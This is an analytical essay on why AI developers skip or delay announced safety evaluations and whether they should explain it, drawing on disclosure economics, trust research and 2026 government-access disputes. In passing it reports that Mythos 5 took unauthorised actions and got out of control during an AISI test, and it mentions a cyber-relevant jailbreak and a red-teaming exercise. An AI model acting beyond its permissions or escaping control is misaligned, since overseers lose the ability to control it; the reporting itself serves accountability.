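Announced commitments can still influence what a company does. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its safety framework required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was pausing only some of its work, so Karnofsky may be right about significant slowdowns. But without a published framework, there would have been no commitment for OpenAI to follow or for outsiders to cite.

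### A required minimum list

One solution is to require every developer of frontier models to run a minimum list of tests or explain why it skipped any. If the list included the ten tests that Alder announced, Alder and Birch would each have to explain why it skipped two, so Birch would gain nothing by announcing no tests.

This solves the problem for the listed tests, but the duty no longer comes from the developer's announcement. Birch would owe its explanations because someone had imposed the list, and whoever imposed it would have to justify it on other grounds, such as the danger to the public. The argument from commitment would apply only to tests that a developer announces beyond the list. Developers would still have an incentive to stay silent about those, and Alder would still be safer not mentioning an eleventh test it was considering.

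The list would also need regular revision, since Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that named benchmarks could soon be out of date. It would be better to list the questions developers have to answer, such as whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and let them choose the test. They might choose an easy one, so they should have to name it before they see the result.

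Lawmakers would also need a source for the list. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that companies already follow. thezvi uses this point against him, arguing that if companies commit to less, lawmakers will have less to build on. Similarly, if fear of having to explain omissions discourages developers from voluntarily announcing tests now, a future list may be shorter. Lawmakers could limit the damage by basing the list on tests that developers have actually run, which they can partly find in past system cards, instead of waiting for new promises.

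## What outsiders infer from silence and how it affects trust

In 1981, two economists showed that a seller may gain nothing by hiding information about a product, because sensible buyers will assume the worst. If people treated AI developers this way, a duty to explain missed evaluations would add little. Developers with a harmless reason would publish it to avoid suspicion, and everyone would conclude that those that stayed silent had a bad reason. But this reasoning depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI evaluations, and research on how people respond to silence suggests that many are not suspicious enough.

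### Why silence might be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, but he can say nothing or give a minimum number. If he says there are at least six, buyers should assume there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see these buyers again.

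Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld data is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom thought the model could also describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

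The same logic can apply to reasons for missing a test. Suppose four developers each miss an outside hacking test. The first developer's evaluator had a server failure, the second was short of staff, the third wanted to keep its launch date, and the fourth stopped the test because the early results were alarming. If all four stay silent, readers suspect them equally. The first developer can improve its reputation by explaining the server failure. Readers then think worse of the remaining three, so the understaffed developer explains itself too. The third developer's reason is embarrassing, but it also speaks up to avoid being suspected of hiding alarming results. Only the fourth stays silent, and readers can infer that its results were alarming. Economists call this process unravelling.

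Unravelling requires four things:

1. Outsiders know that the developer missed the test.
2. They know that the developer has something to disclose.
3. The developer can disclose it cheaply but can't lie about it.
4. Readers treat silence as bad news.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that the person drawing conclusions from silence is the buyer. A buyer who suspects a box is empty won't pay for it. But a company that uses an AI model to write software may not care whether the developer skipped a test of the model's help with biological weapons, because the skipped test doesn't make the product less useful to the company. The people at risk are mostly not customers, so they can't respond by refusing to buy. Even if everyone drew the right conclusion from silence, the developer might lose few sales.

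### Tests that nobody knows are missing

Readers can't be suspicious about a test they have never heard of. Milgrom's buyer knows how much data the salesman has, but a developer's readers may not know how many tests it ran. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, gets bad results in two and reports only the other eight. Readers who know there were ten should assume the worst about the missing two, but those who don't know see eight good results out of eight and may think better of this developer than of one that reported all ten. Announcing the tests beforehand helps only readers who look up how many were announced.

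### Developers that may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One of his explanations was that investors may not know whether a manager has any such information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

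A simple example shows how much a developer could hide. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. One developer in four never ran the test and can't prove that it didn't. Each of the others publishes its score only if it is higher than the score readers would assume from silence.

In this example, developers that score below the cut-off of 33 stay silent. They make up a quarter of all developers, and another quarter have no score. The untested models would have averaged 50 and the hidden scores average about 17, so readers are right to expect a score of 33 from a silent developer. They are somewhat worried, but they can't conclude that any particular developer is hiding a bad result. If *p* is the share of developers with no score, the cut-off is 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*). Even if only one developer in 100 had no score, those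 that scored below about 9 could still hide.

Because Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company hadn't finished its tests or was withholding the results. A notice that a test hadn't been run would have helped even without a reason, because people who believe a test didn't take place can't suspect the developer of hiding the score.

Dye's problem is less serious for reasons than for results. A developer that skips a test may not know what the test would have found, but somebody at the company usually knows why it didn't happen. Sometimes nobody does, for example because several teams each thought another was running the test. Even then, the developer can report that nobody was responsible for it.

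### When explaining is costly

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that firms may rationally withhold information if disclosing it is costly. Richardson (2001) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explaining that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before a firm discloses it.

Suppose that readers rate developers' reasons from 0 to 100, with 100 the most harmless, that every rating is equally likely, and that explaining hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points. A developer whose reason deserves 20 ends up with 10 if it explains. It also ends up with 10 if it and every developer below it stay silent, because readers give silent developers their average rating. The worst fifth therefore say nothing. If explaining hurts as much as losing 25 points, the worst half say nothing and readers rate silence at 25. This change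 mainly silences developers with middling reasons, but it also helps those with the worst ones, because readers now group them with developers whose reasons are better.

Explaining a dropped or delayed evaluation takes only a few sentences, but publishing them may harm the developer. The explanation could help someone sue the company, reveal its plans to competitors or give critics material, as the dates in Anthropic's account of its cyber testing incidents did. A developer that expects this may prefer to be vague. The risk is lower for everyone if most developers publish their reasons, because a single notice then attracts less attention.

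According to Richarson, Verrecchia later found that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. A developer might therefore find it easier to withhold the result of a small, inconclusive test than that of a large one. Disclosure can also become less harmful to a firm over time. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper, suggests that this could help explain why some companies report their accounts late. Similarly, a developer might explain a missed test only after its next model has come out and the reason no longer interests its competitors. The explanation would still be useful to researchers but too late for most customers.

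### When readers can't check the reason

Grossman's result applies only to claims that someone can check afterwards. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. A stock phrase about a missed test is also too vague to check. If readers accept it, the developer with the worst reason can publish the phrase instead of staying silent.

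Readers would do better to treat a stock phrase given as the reason for dropping or delaying an evaluation the same way they treat silence. Grossman similarly suggests that when a seller could cheaply guarantee a claim but doesn't, buyers would assume the claim was false and ignore it.

Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against lying when disclosure costs nothing and buyers can check what sellers disclose. Even on this view, developers would need to face some penalty for publishing a false reason. People who oppose a duty to explain on economic grounds should therefore support at least a duty not to mislead.

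Grossman found that a seller who can't easily prove a product's quality can offer a warranty instead. A carmaker that can't describe how well it builds its cars can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers will be suspicious if it offers less than full cover. Similarly, a developer that can't give its reason could restrict access to the model until the test is complete, or promise to withdraw a feature if the test goes badly. A developer hiding alarming results would lose money by taking either step.

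### How a norm of explaining changes the odds

Silence is more informative when developers with harmless reasons usually speak up. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five missed evaluations has a bad cause, such as alarming early results that led the developer to stop the test. Suppose also that developers stay silent in 90% of these cases and in 50% of the harmless ones.

Suppose that out of 1,000 missed evaluations, 200 have a bad cause and 800 have a harmless one, and that developers stay silent in 180 of the bad cases and 400 of the harmless ones. An outsider who sees an unexplained omission should then put the chance of a bad cause at 180 out of 580, or 31%. This is higher than the 20% for all missed evaluations, but most of the unexplained omissions still have a harmless cause.

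Now suppose that a norm of publishing reasons reduces silence in harmless cases to 5%, or that secrecy rules keep it at 30%.

| Silence in harmless cases | Silent, bad cause | Silent, harmless cause | Chance that silence means a bad cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, no norm | 180 | 400 | 31% |
| 30%, norm limited by secrecy rules | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 5%, strong norm | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The strong norm makes silence much more informative, even though developers with bad causes behave the same under both norms. Under the limited norm, Milgrom's extreme scepticism, which assumes the worst about every silent developer, would be wrong about most of them. Even under the strong norm, 40 of the 220 silent developers would have done nothing worse than fail to explain themselves. An unexplained omission would justify questions and caution in every case, but not a firm accusation.

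The calculation depends heavily on how common bad causes are. If only one missed evaluation in 20 had a bad cause, the chance that an unexplained one did would be 9% without a norm and 49% under the strong norm. Nobody knows the true proportion for AI developers, partly because so many missed evaluations go unexplained.

If silence became this damaging, more developers with bad causes would probably publish a reason. Suppose they stayed silent in only half of bad cases. Under the strong norm, silence would then mean a 71% chance of a bad cause. But the proportion of bad causes among developers that gave a reason would rise from about 3% to about 12%, and some of those reasons would be misleading. A norm of explaining therefore makes it more important that outsiders can check the reasons.

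### Whether people are suspicious enough

The economic argument also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and laboratory evidence suggests that many don't. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or withhold it, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more if the guess was accurate, while the first earned more if it was high.

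If both players reasoned perfectly, the first would reveal every number from 2 upwards, and the second would respond to silence by guessing 1. In practice, first players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many second players were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. The players who withheld numbers were good at predicting how others would react, so their silence was a sensible response to the second players' lack of scepticism.

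Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among players who did not get repeated feedback. Most people who read about AI are in a similar position, because they may never learn why a developer missed a test and so can't find out whether they were too trusting. The experiment shows that some people fail to treat silence as a bad sign even when the rules are simple and they know that the other player has seen the number. It used small numbers and modest payments, so it can't show how a bank would respond to a missing hacking test.

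Hollywood studios usually show films to critics before release but sometimes choose not to. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. The 163 films that studios withheld from critics scored about 32 points lower on average than the rest on a percentile scale of critics' ratings.

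If filmgoers made the right inference when a film was withheld from critics, withheld films shouldn't earn more than similar films of the same quality. Brown and colleagues estimated that they earned 20% to 30% more at the American box office, after accounting for critics' ratings, budgets, advertising, genre and other differences. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), an earlier analysis of 1,303 films, put the difference at 10% to 30%. Audiences also rated withheld films lower than the critics' ratings would predict, which suggests they had expected something better.

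The 2013 paper compared a model in which filmgoers reason perfectly about why a studio would withhold a film with one in which they take only a limited number of reasoning steps. A filmgoer who takes no steps treats a withheld film as average. A studio that expects this will withhold every below-average film, and a filmgoer who anticipates that will think less of all withheld films. The limited-reasoning model fitted the data better, mainly because the perfect-reasoning model could not account for the extra revenue.

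Studios withheld about 6% of the films in the first six years and 18% in the last four. They may have been learning that filmgoers didn't punish them for it. If AI developers learn the same about missed evaluations, unexplained omissions could become more common without anyone deciding they should.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't prove that withholding a film from critics increases its revenue. The films studios choose to withhold tend to be cheaper, have less famous actors, and are more often horror or suspense. Studios may withhold the films that bad reviews would hurt most, and an acclaimed film would probably gain nothing from being withheld. Too few films were withheld in the years up to 2005 to show a clear effect for that period.

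Large companies that buy AI services have more at stake than someone buying a cinema ticket, and can pay staff to read system cards. They may therefore be more suspicious of silence, as investors can be when a company's accounts are late. However, filmgoers could judge a film for themselves within two hours, and critics' ratings were available by the Monday after release, while a customer may use an AI model for years without learning whether it would have failed the missing test. The mixed evidence from films is therefore a reason to doubt that customers alone will discipline AI developers, though it doesn't show how large the problem is.

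### Whether reasons make decisions more acceptable

A developer might publish its reasons in the hope of gaining trust. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues tested a related idea about public authorities in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). They gave people descriptions of decisions in schools and varied how open the process was. People accepted the procedure more readily when the decision makers were open about it. But carefully justifying a decision made behind closed doors could work as well as letting people watch, unless the open discussion came close to an ideal of fair and reasoned debate.

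This suggests that publishing reasons could help. A careful account afterwards may be enough to make a developer's decision acceptable, even if the developer doesn't publish its internal emails or admit reporters to its release meetings. The comparison is imperfect because a school's decision makers are supposed to represent the people affected, while a private developer is not.

In another of de Fine Licht's experiments, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), openness helped less, and could even do harm, when a decision traded human life or well-being against money. People often find such trade-offs offensive, however careful the explanation. A developer that skips a biological test to save three weeks has made a trade-off of this kind. It shouldn't expect the public to like the reason, and may be tempted to publish a more comfortable one.

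*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples on how people respond to explanations. Explanations strongly affected whether people considered a decision fair and how they behaved afterwards, including whether they cooperated or retaliated. The effects were larger when the outcome was bad for the people concerned.

Excuses worked better than justifications. The three researchers based their predictions on a theory that people who suffer a bad outcome ask whether things would have gone better under a different decision, whether the decision maker could have acted differently, and whether it should have. An excuse addresses the second question, while a justification addresses the third and seems to persuade people less.

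A developer that missed an evaluation for several reasons already has an incentive to give only the most flattering one, and these findings suggest that blaming its evaluator's servers will also work better than defending its launch date. Requiring developers to say who decided to release the model would help, because an excuse for missing the test would then no longer hide the separate decision to release without it.

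### Failures of competence and of integrity

People respond differently to a mistake and to dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a videotaped job interview with an applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous accounting job. Some participants heard that the applicant hadn't known the rules properly, and others heard that the applicant had broken them on purpose. The applicant either apologised or denied responsibility.

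An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. This is probably because people think a person can become more competent, so an apology suggests that the mistake won't happen again, whereas they treat a single dishonest act as evidence of character, and an apology confirms the act. But an apology was the better choice if evidence of guilt emerged later.

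A developer that forgot to book an evaluator therefore has good reason to admit it, especially if it also describes how it will prevent a repeat. But one that stopped a test to avoid a bad result has a strong incentive to deny it or call it a scheduling error. Published reasons could then be most candid when the public needs them least. However, a developer has much more to lose from a false denial if it expects its employees or evaluators to contradict the denial later.

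In *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), Ferrin, Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when someone accused of a breach declines to say whether the accusation is true. In two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, this reticence was a poor response to charges of either dishonesty or incompetence. It did nothing to dispel suspicions of dishonesty, just as an apology doesn't, and it gave no more sign than a denial that an incompetent person would improve.

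People in these studies punished silence more than the film results would suggest, probably because they had already heard a specific accusation and could see that the accused person was avoiding it. Most people who use an AI model have heard no accusation. A developer may therefore lose little trust by staying silent about a missed test that nobody has noticed, but much more once a journalist or legislator asks about it. Google faced such questions when British parliamentarians wrote to it about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

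### Surveys of trust in AI developers

The Pew Research Center (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that roughly six in ten American adults, and more than half of the AI experts it surveyed, had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew asked these questions in 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the testing incidents of July 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

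The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, but about four in five said they would be more willing if there were assurances, such as monitoring of whether a system works reliably. People don't always act as they predict in surveys, and someone who likes the idea of assurance might never check whether an announced test was carried out.

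The two surveys and the experiments described above did not examine how people react when a developer misses an announced safety evaluation without explaining why. The evidence on silence comes from studies of number games, films and accused employees, and the evidence on reasons comes largely from studies of public authorities and workplaces. It is reasonable to expect some of these findings to apply to AI developers, but they do not support a precise estimate of the effect.

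The market rewards openness only if people distrust a silent developer more than a similar one that explained itself. Grossman and Milgrom predicted that silence would have this effect, but low general trust doesn't mean that it already does. Someone who distrusts every AI company equally has learned nothing from the omission of a particular test.

### Trust and deserved trust

A developer can gain undeserved trust with a persuasive but misleading excuse, which may make people feel better about a model while they know less about its dangers. A truthful reason can also reduce trust, and should do so if the developer skipped the test out of carelessness. A drop in trust after an honest notice is therefore no evidence that the notice was a mistake.

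Published reasons are valuable to the public if they help people tell which developers deserve trust. In the worked example, a strong norm of publishing reasons makes readers more suspicious of silent developers and slightly less suspicious of those that explain, without making readers more trusting on average. Both changes bring their beliefs closer to the truth, as long as the published reasons are mostly honest.

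Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing participants a developer's announcement of ten safety tests and a system card with results for nine. One group would get no comment on the missing test, a second would be told only that it was omitted, a third would get a stock phrase, and a fourth would get a specific reason. The researchers would vary whether the real cause was harmless or bad, then ask participants to estimate the chance of a bad cause and decide whether to use the model. They should also record how many people in the first group noticed that a test was missing. The best form of notice would be the one that brought people's estimates closest to the truth, even if another made them like the developer more.

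## When security or confidentiality prevents a full explanation

A developer can have a good reason for missing an evaluation and an equally good reason for not publishing the explanation. Publishing it might help attackers, reveal trade secrets or breach a contract with an evaluator, or a government might have classified the information or asked the developer not to disclose it. Each of these grounds can justify withholding some information, but usually much less than the developer would withhold by saying nothing.

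### How much each ground covers

A developer that says nothing withholds the fact that it dropped or delayed the evaluation, the reason, and any technical or commercial details. Security and confidentiality don't justify withholding all of these equally.

| Ground | Fact of the omission | Cause | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would help attackers | Rarely | Sometimes, until the developer fixes a flaw | Often |
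| A government has classified it or asked for silence | Only if the law forbids saying it | Often if classified, less clearly if a government only asked | Often |
| It would expose trade secrets | No | Occasionally, if it concerns an unreleased product | Often |
| A contract with an evaluator forbids it | No | Rarely | Sometimes, for example the evaluator's test questions |

A developer may stop a test of its safeguards because the testers have found a way past them. If it publishes this reason immediately, attackers learn that a working method exists and may look for it, so the developer can reasonably wait until it has fixed the flaw. Saying only that the test is unfinished helps attackers much less, because they would try the safeguards anyway. But even that statement can be too specific, since a developer that announced it hadn't tested its safeguards in Hungarian would show attackers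 which language to use. It could say instead that it hadn't tested every language.

People who know classified information are legally bound to protect it, and disclosing it can be a crime. An official's request for secrecy is not legally binding, so a developer that agrees to one has chosen to do so and can say that publicly.

An episode from June 2026 suggests how much a company can disclose when a government intervenes for security reasons. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic restricted access for all users. The public learned who had intervened and why. Anthropic could even dispute the decision by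 pointing out that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on the market for months, an argument people could follow without seeing the prompts.

Trade secrets are mostly details, such as how a company trained a model or what it plans to sell next. If an evaluation is late because the company changed an unreleased product, it can say that the product changed without saying how. It is hard to imagine how competitors could profit from learning only that a hacking test didn't take place.

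Contracts are the weakest reason for withholding an explanation, because the developer usually helped to write them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers give outside assessors access to private information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If a restriction protects the developer, as when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text, the developer can waive it. If it protects the evaluator's test questions, saying that the test is missing doesn't require revealing any of them. Both parties could also agree at the start that either may state whether and when the evaluation took place.

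### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. The company had never promised AISI early access, so this wasn't an announced evaluation, but giving AISI models before release was a well-established practice. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had said in September 2025 that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

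Outside testing mattered for Mythos 5.1, the model that the UK's AISI did not test. It has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic limits it to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme the company formed after launching the original Mythos. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports, citing the Financial Times, that similar American organisations did get access. ITPro asked Anthropic why AISI did not, but had received no answer when it published the article on 9 September.

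People have said fairly little on the record. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The quoted statement didn't mention Mythos 5.1. Two days before the article appeared, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, had written to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He didn't mention the model either. But in a letter published later that month, AISI told the committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (reported in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

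Most of the other information came from unnamed sources. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report, cites a British government source as saying that AISI had definitely not tested the model and that national security officials were worried the institute might lose access to the most advanced models altogether. Some officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but the Financial Times could not confirm this. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. This hints at a cause, but Anthropic did not state one.

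Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an embarrassing result. AISI had recently reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of its tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put that report and the withholding together in its headline, but noted that Anthropic had not linked them. AISI's letter is evidence against this theory, because if Anthropic was withholding the model from every foreign organisation, it hadn't singled out AISI. But the letter relays what Anthropic told AISI, and it describes the scope of the restriction without identifying who wanted it.

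None of the four grounds seems to justify saying nothing. Anthropic told AISI how far the restriction extended, and AISI told Parliament, with no apparent harm, so the omission itself did not need to be secret. If the cause was a request from the US government, Anthropic might have had reason not to describe the government's concerns. But it could still have written that AISI had not tested the model because Anthropic was restricting it to American organisations for the time being. That would have addressed most of the suspicion about retaliation.

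Anthropic may have had other motives for silence that are understandable but are not security reasons. Three months earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market for several weeks, and a company in that position has good reason not to blame the government in public. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Minval Politika, and companies about to do so tend to say little.

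### The White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, and that officials wanted to review the models before international partners saw them. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly when his article came out.

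A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the request, telling Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to models unless the policy only requires the United States to go first. According to the Cabinet Office, AISI had tested Astra before its release three weeks earlier. AISI had also received Mythos and Fable early. American testers may have finished with those models before AISI started. If they hadn't, the policy was new, contrary to what the official said.

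There is a serious security case for testing a model in its home country first. Government evaluators often work with versions that have few or no safeguards, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk that an outsider could obtain the model or that it could get out of control, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. US officials might also want to warn American companies about a new hacking ability before anyone else learns of it.

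The case is weaker for models already on sale. If Politico's sources are right, ordinary customers could use Opus 5.5 while an allied government's testers were still waiting for their special access. Excluding AISI could also mean missing dangers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, so the comparison is better evidence of what AISI contributed than of what CAISI missed.

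Nothing in the request needed to stay secret, since an official was willing to explain the policy to a reporter. The companies could have said in their system cards that AISI had not yet received the models, that a government had asked them to wait, and that they would hand the models over once American testing was complete. Without such a notice, British officials, customers and journalists had to rely on leaks.

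The dispute had eased by October, when the White House reportedly reversed its position. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all of them. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Asked about access to frontier AI systems, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

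AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it evidently still works with OpenAI. Nobody appears to have said publicly whether it received Mythos 5.1. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release, and listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in British policy. The committee also distinguished AISI's role from that of a regulator. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asked developers to be open about the risks they know of and to let independent experts check how they manage them. The request is not binding, and AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill.

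That dependence makes AISI a poor source of news about missed tests, because an evaluator that complains may not get access to the next model. In 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused early access, contrary to what they agreed at Bletchley, and to report the justification each one gave. Ministers would then take the political risk instead of the testers. But a government that wants good relations with American companies also has a reason to keep quiet, and in September 2026 the Cabinet Office talked about Astra.

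### CAISI's halted publications

Governments also run safety evaluations, and the US government has lately been less open about its own than most developers are about theirs. It was still publicizing them around 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

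The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website before the month ended and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI. The same people said that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reproduces the Journal's report. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted reply, but said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans.

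Removing the announcement can't have protected a secret, because copies remained online. But it withdrew the government's public statement that the tests would happen. If CAISI had then quietly dropped its work with xAI, outsiders could have cited only an unofficial copy of a deleted page. There is no sign that it did, and Transformer's two sources said in July that CAISI was still testing models as before.

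The order to stop publishing has a better defence. A detailed government assessment of which model is best at breaking into networks could help attackers choose one. Rival states could also learn from it how good American models are and what American testers can't yet measure. Developers might hand over more sensitive versions if they were sure the results would stay inside the government. If a new process was about to replace the old one, officials might also reasonably not want two offices issuing different verdicts on the same model.

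All these arguments support cutting details from the reports or pausing them briefly, but not stopping them all indefinitely. AISI has published how often Astra succeeded against a simulated company network, how long the attempts took and what they cost, so an allied government evidently thinks such results can be public. CAISI also wouldn't help an attacker by publishing only a list of the models it had tested, with dates.

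Security may not have been the only motive. According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and were upset that the order seemed to give a new group work CAISI already did. The centre also had practical problems. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

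ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary of the story, attributes the halt to the lack of a leader and a change in oversight. The Journal's sources had attributed it to an order from above. Both explanations may be true. If an official had published one sentence in June giving the reason and an end date, nobody would have to guess at the cause five months later.

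The halt also makes developers' own reports more important. When CAISI can't publish, only the developer can tell the public whether and when CAISI tested a model. Developers can give the testing dates without revealing classified findings, unless the government has forbidden that too.

### The testing framework and the refused documents

The US government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models raises a harder problem, because the plan itself remains hidden. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it. By 15 September, the government had released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, used the subtitle "Very partly" to stress how little of the framework had been disclosed.

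The two sides also reached an agreement in September about producing documents. But in early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the nonprofit declining to produce key documents about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials could defend some of this secrecy. A developer that knew the exact questions and pass marks could train its model to pass, and so could a foreign company hoping to sell in the United States. The framework may also describe classified testing methods. Since companies take part voluntarily, they might leave if the government published what they had told it in confidence. Governments also commonly keep drafts private so that staff can debate them freely.

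Keeping a test plan secret does more damage than keeping a result secret, because the developer and the government could together drop half of the tests and readers would have no reason to question it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that concern over the hidden framework was growing alongside British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. The two concerns reinforce each other, because if only one government runs a test, under rules that only it has read, no outsider can tell when the test is missed.

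The government could publish enough for this purpose without revealing the answers to its tests. It would need to list the types of danger it tests for, which models qualify, when it tests them, and whether it will say afterwards that a test took place. Developers already publish most of this in their own safety frameworks.

### A red-teaming report nobody called secret

A government may leave an evaluation unpublished for reasons other than security. In August 2025, WIRED reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, had completed a study near the end of Joe Biden's presidency but never released it. The study described an October 2024 exercise in which researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the institute had held back this and other AI documents for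 fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

That account also relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, none of the four grounds applied. The makers of the systems might have needed a few weeks or months to fix the problems, but that would have justified only a delay, not permanent silence. Officials who fear a political clash are unlikely to record that as their reason, and a vague reference to security is an obvious substitute. Someone other than the official or company claiming secrecy should therefore be able to check the claim.

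### A public notice that names only the ground

A developer that can't publish its reason can still publish which ground prevents it. For Mythos 5.1, supposing that the suspicion in Whitehall was right, Anthropic might have written:

> AISI did not test this model before release. A government has asked us not to discuss the reason. We will review this notice by 30 November.

This reveals nothing about the government's worries or the model's abilities, but it tells readers that the test is missing and that they shouldn't wait for AISI's results. It also gives journalists and legislators a specific claim to raise with the governments concerned. Similarly, American freedom-of-information law normally requires an agency that withholds a record to name the legal exemption it relies on, and classified information and trade secrets have separate exemptions.

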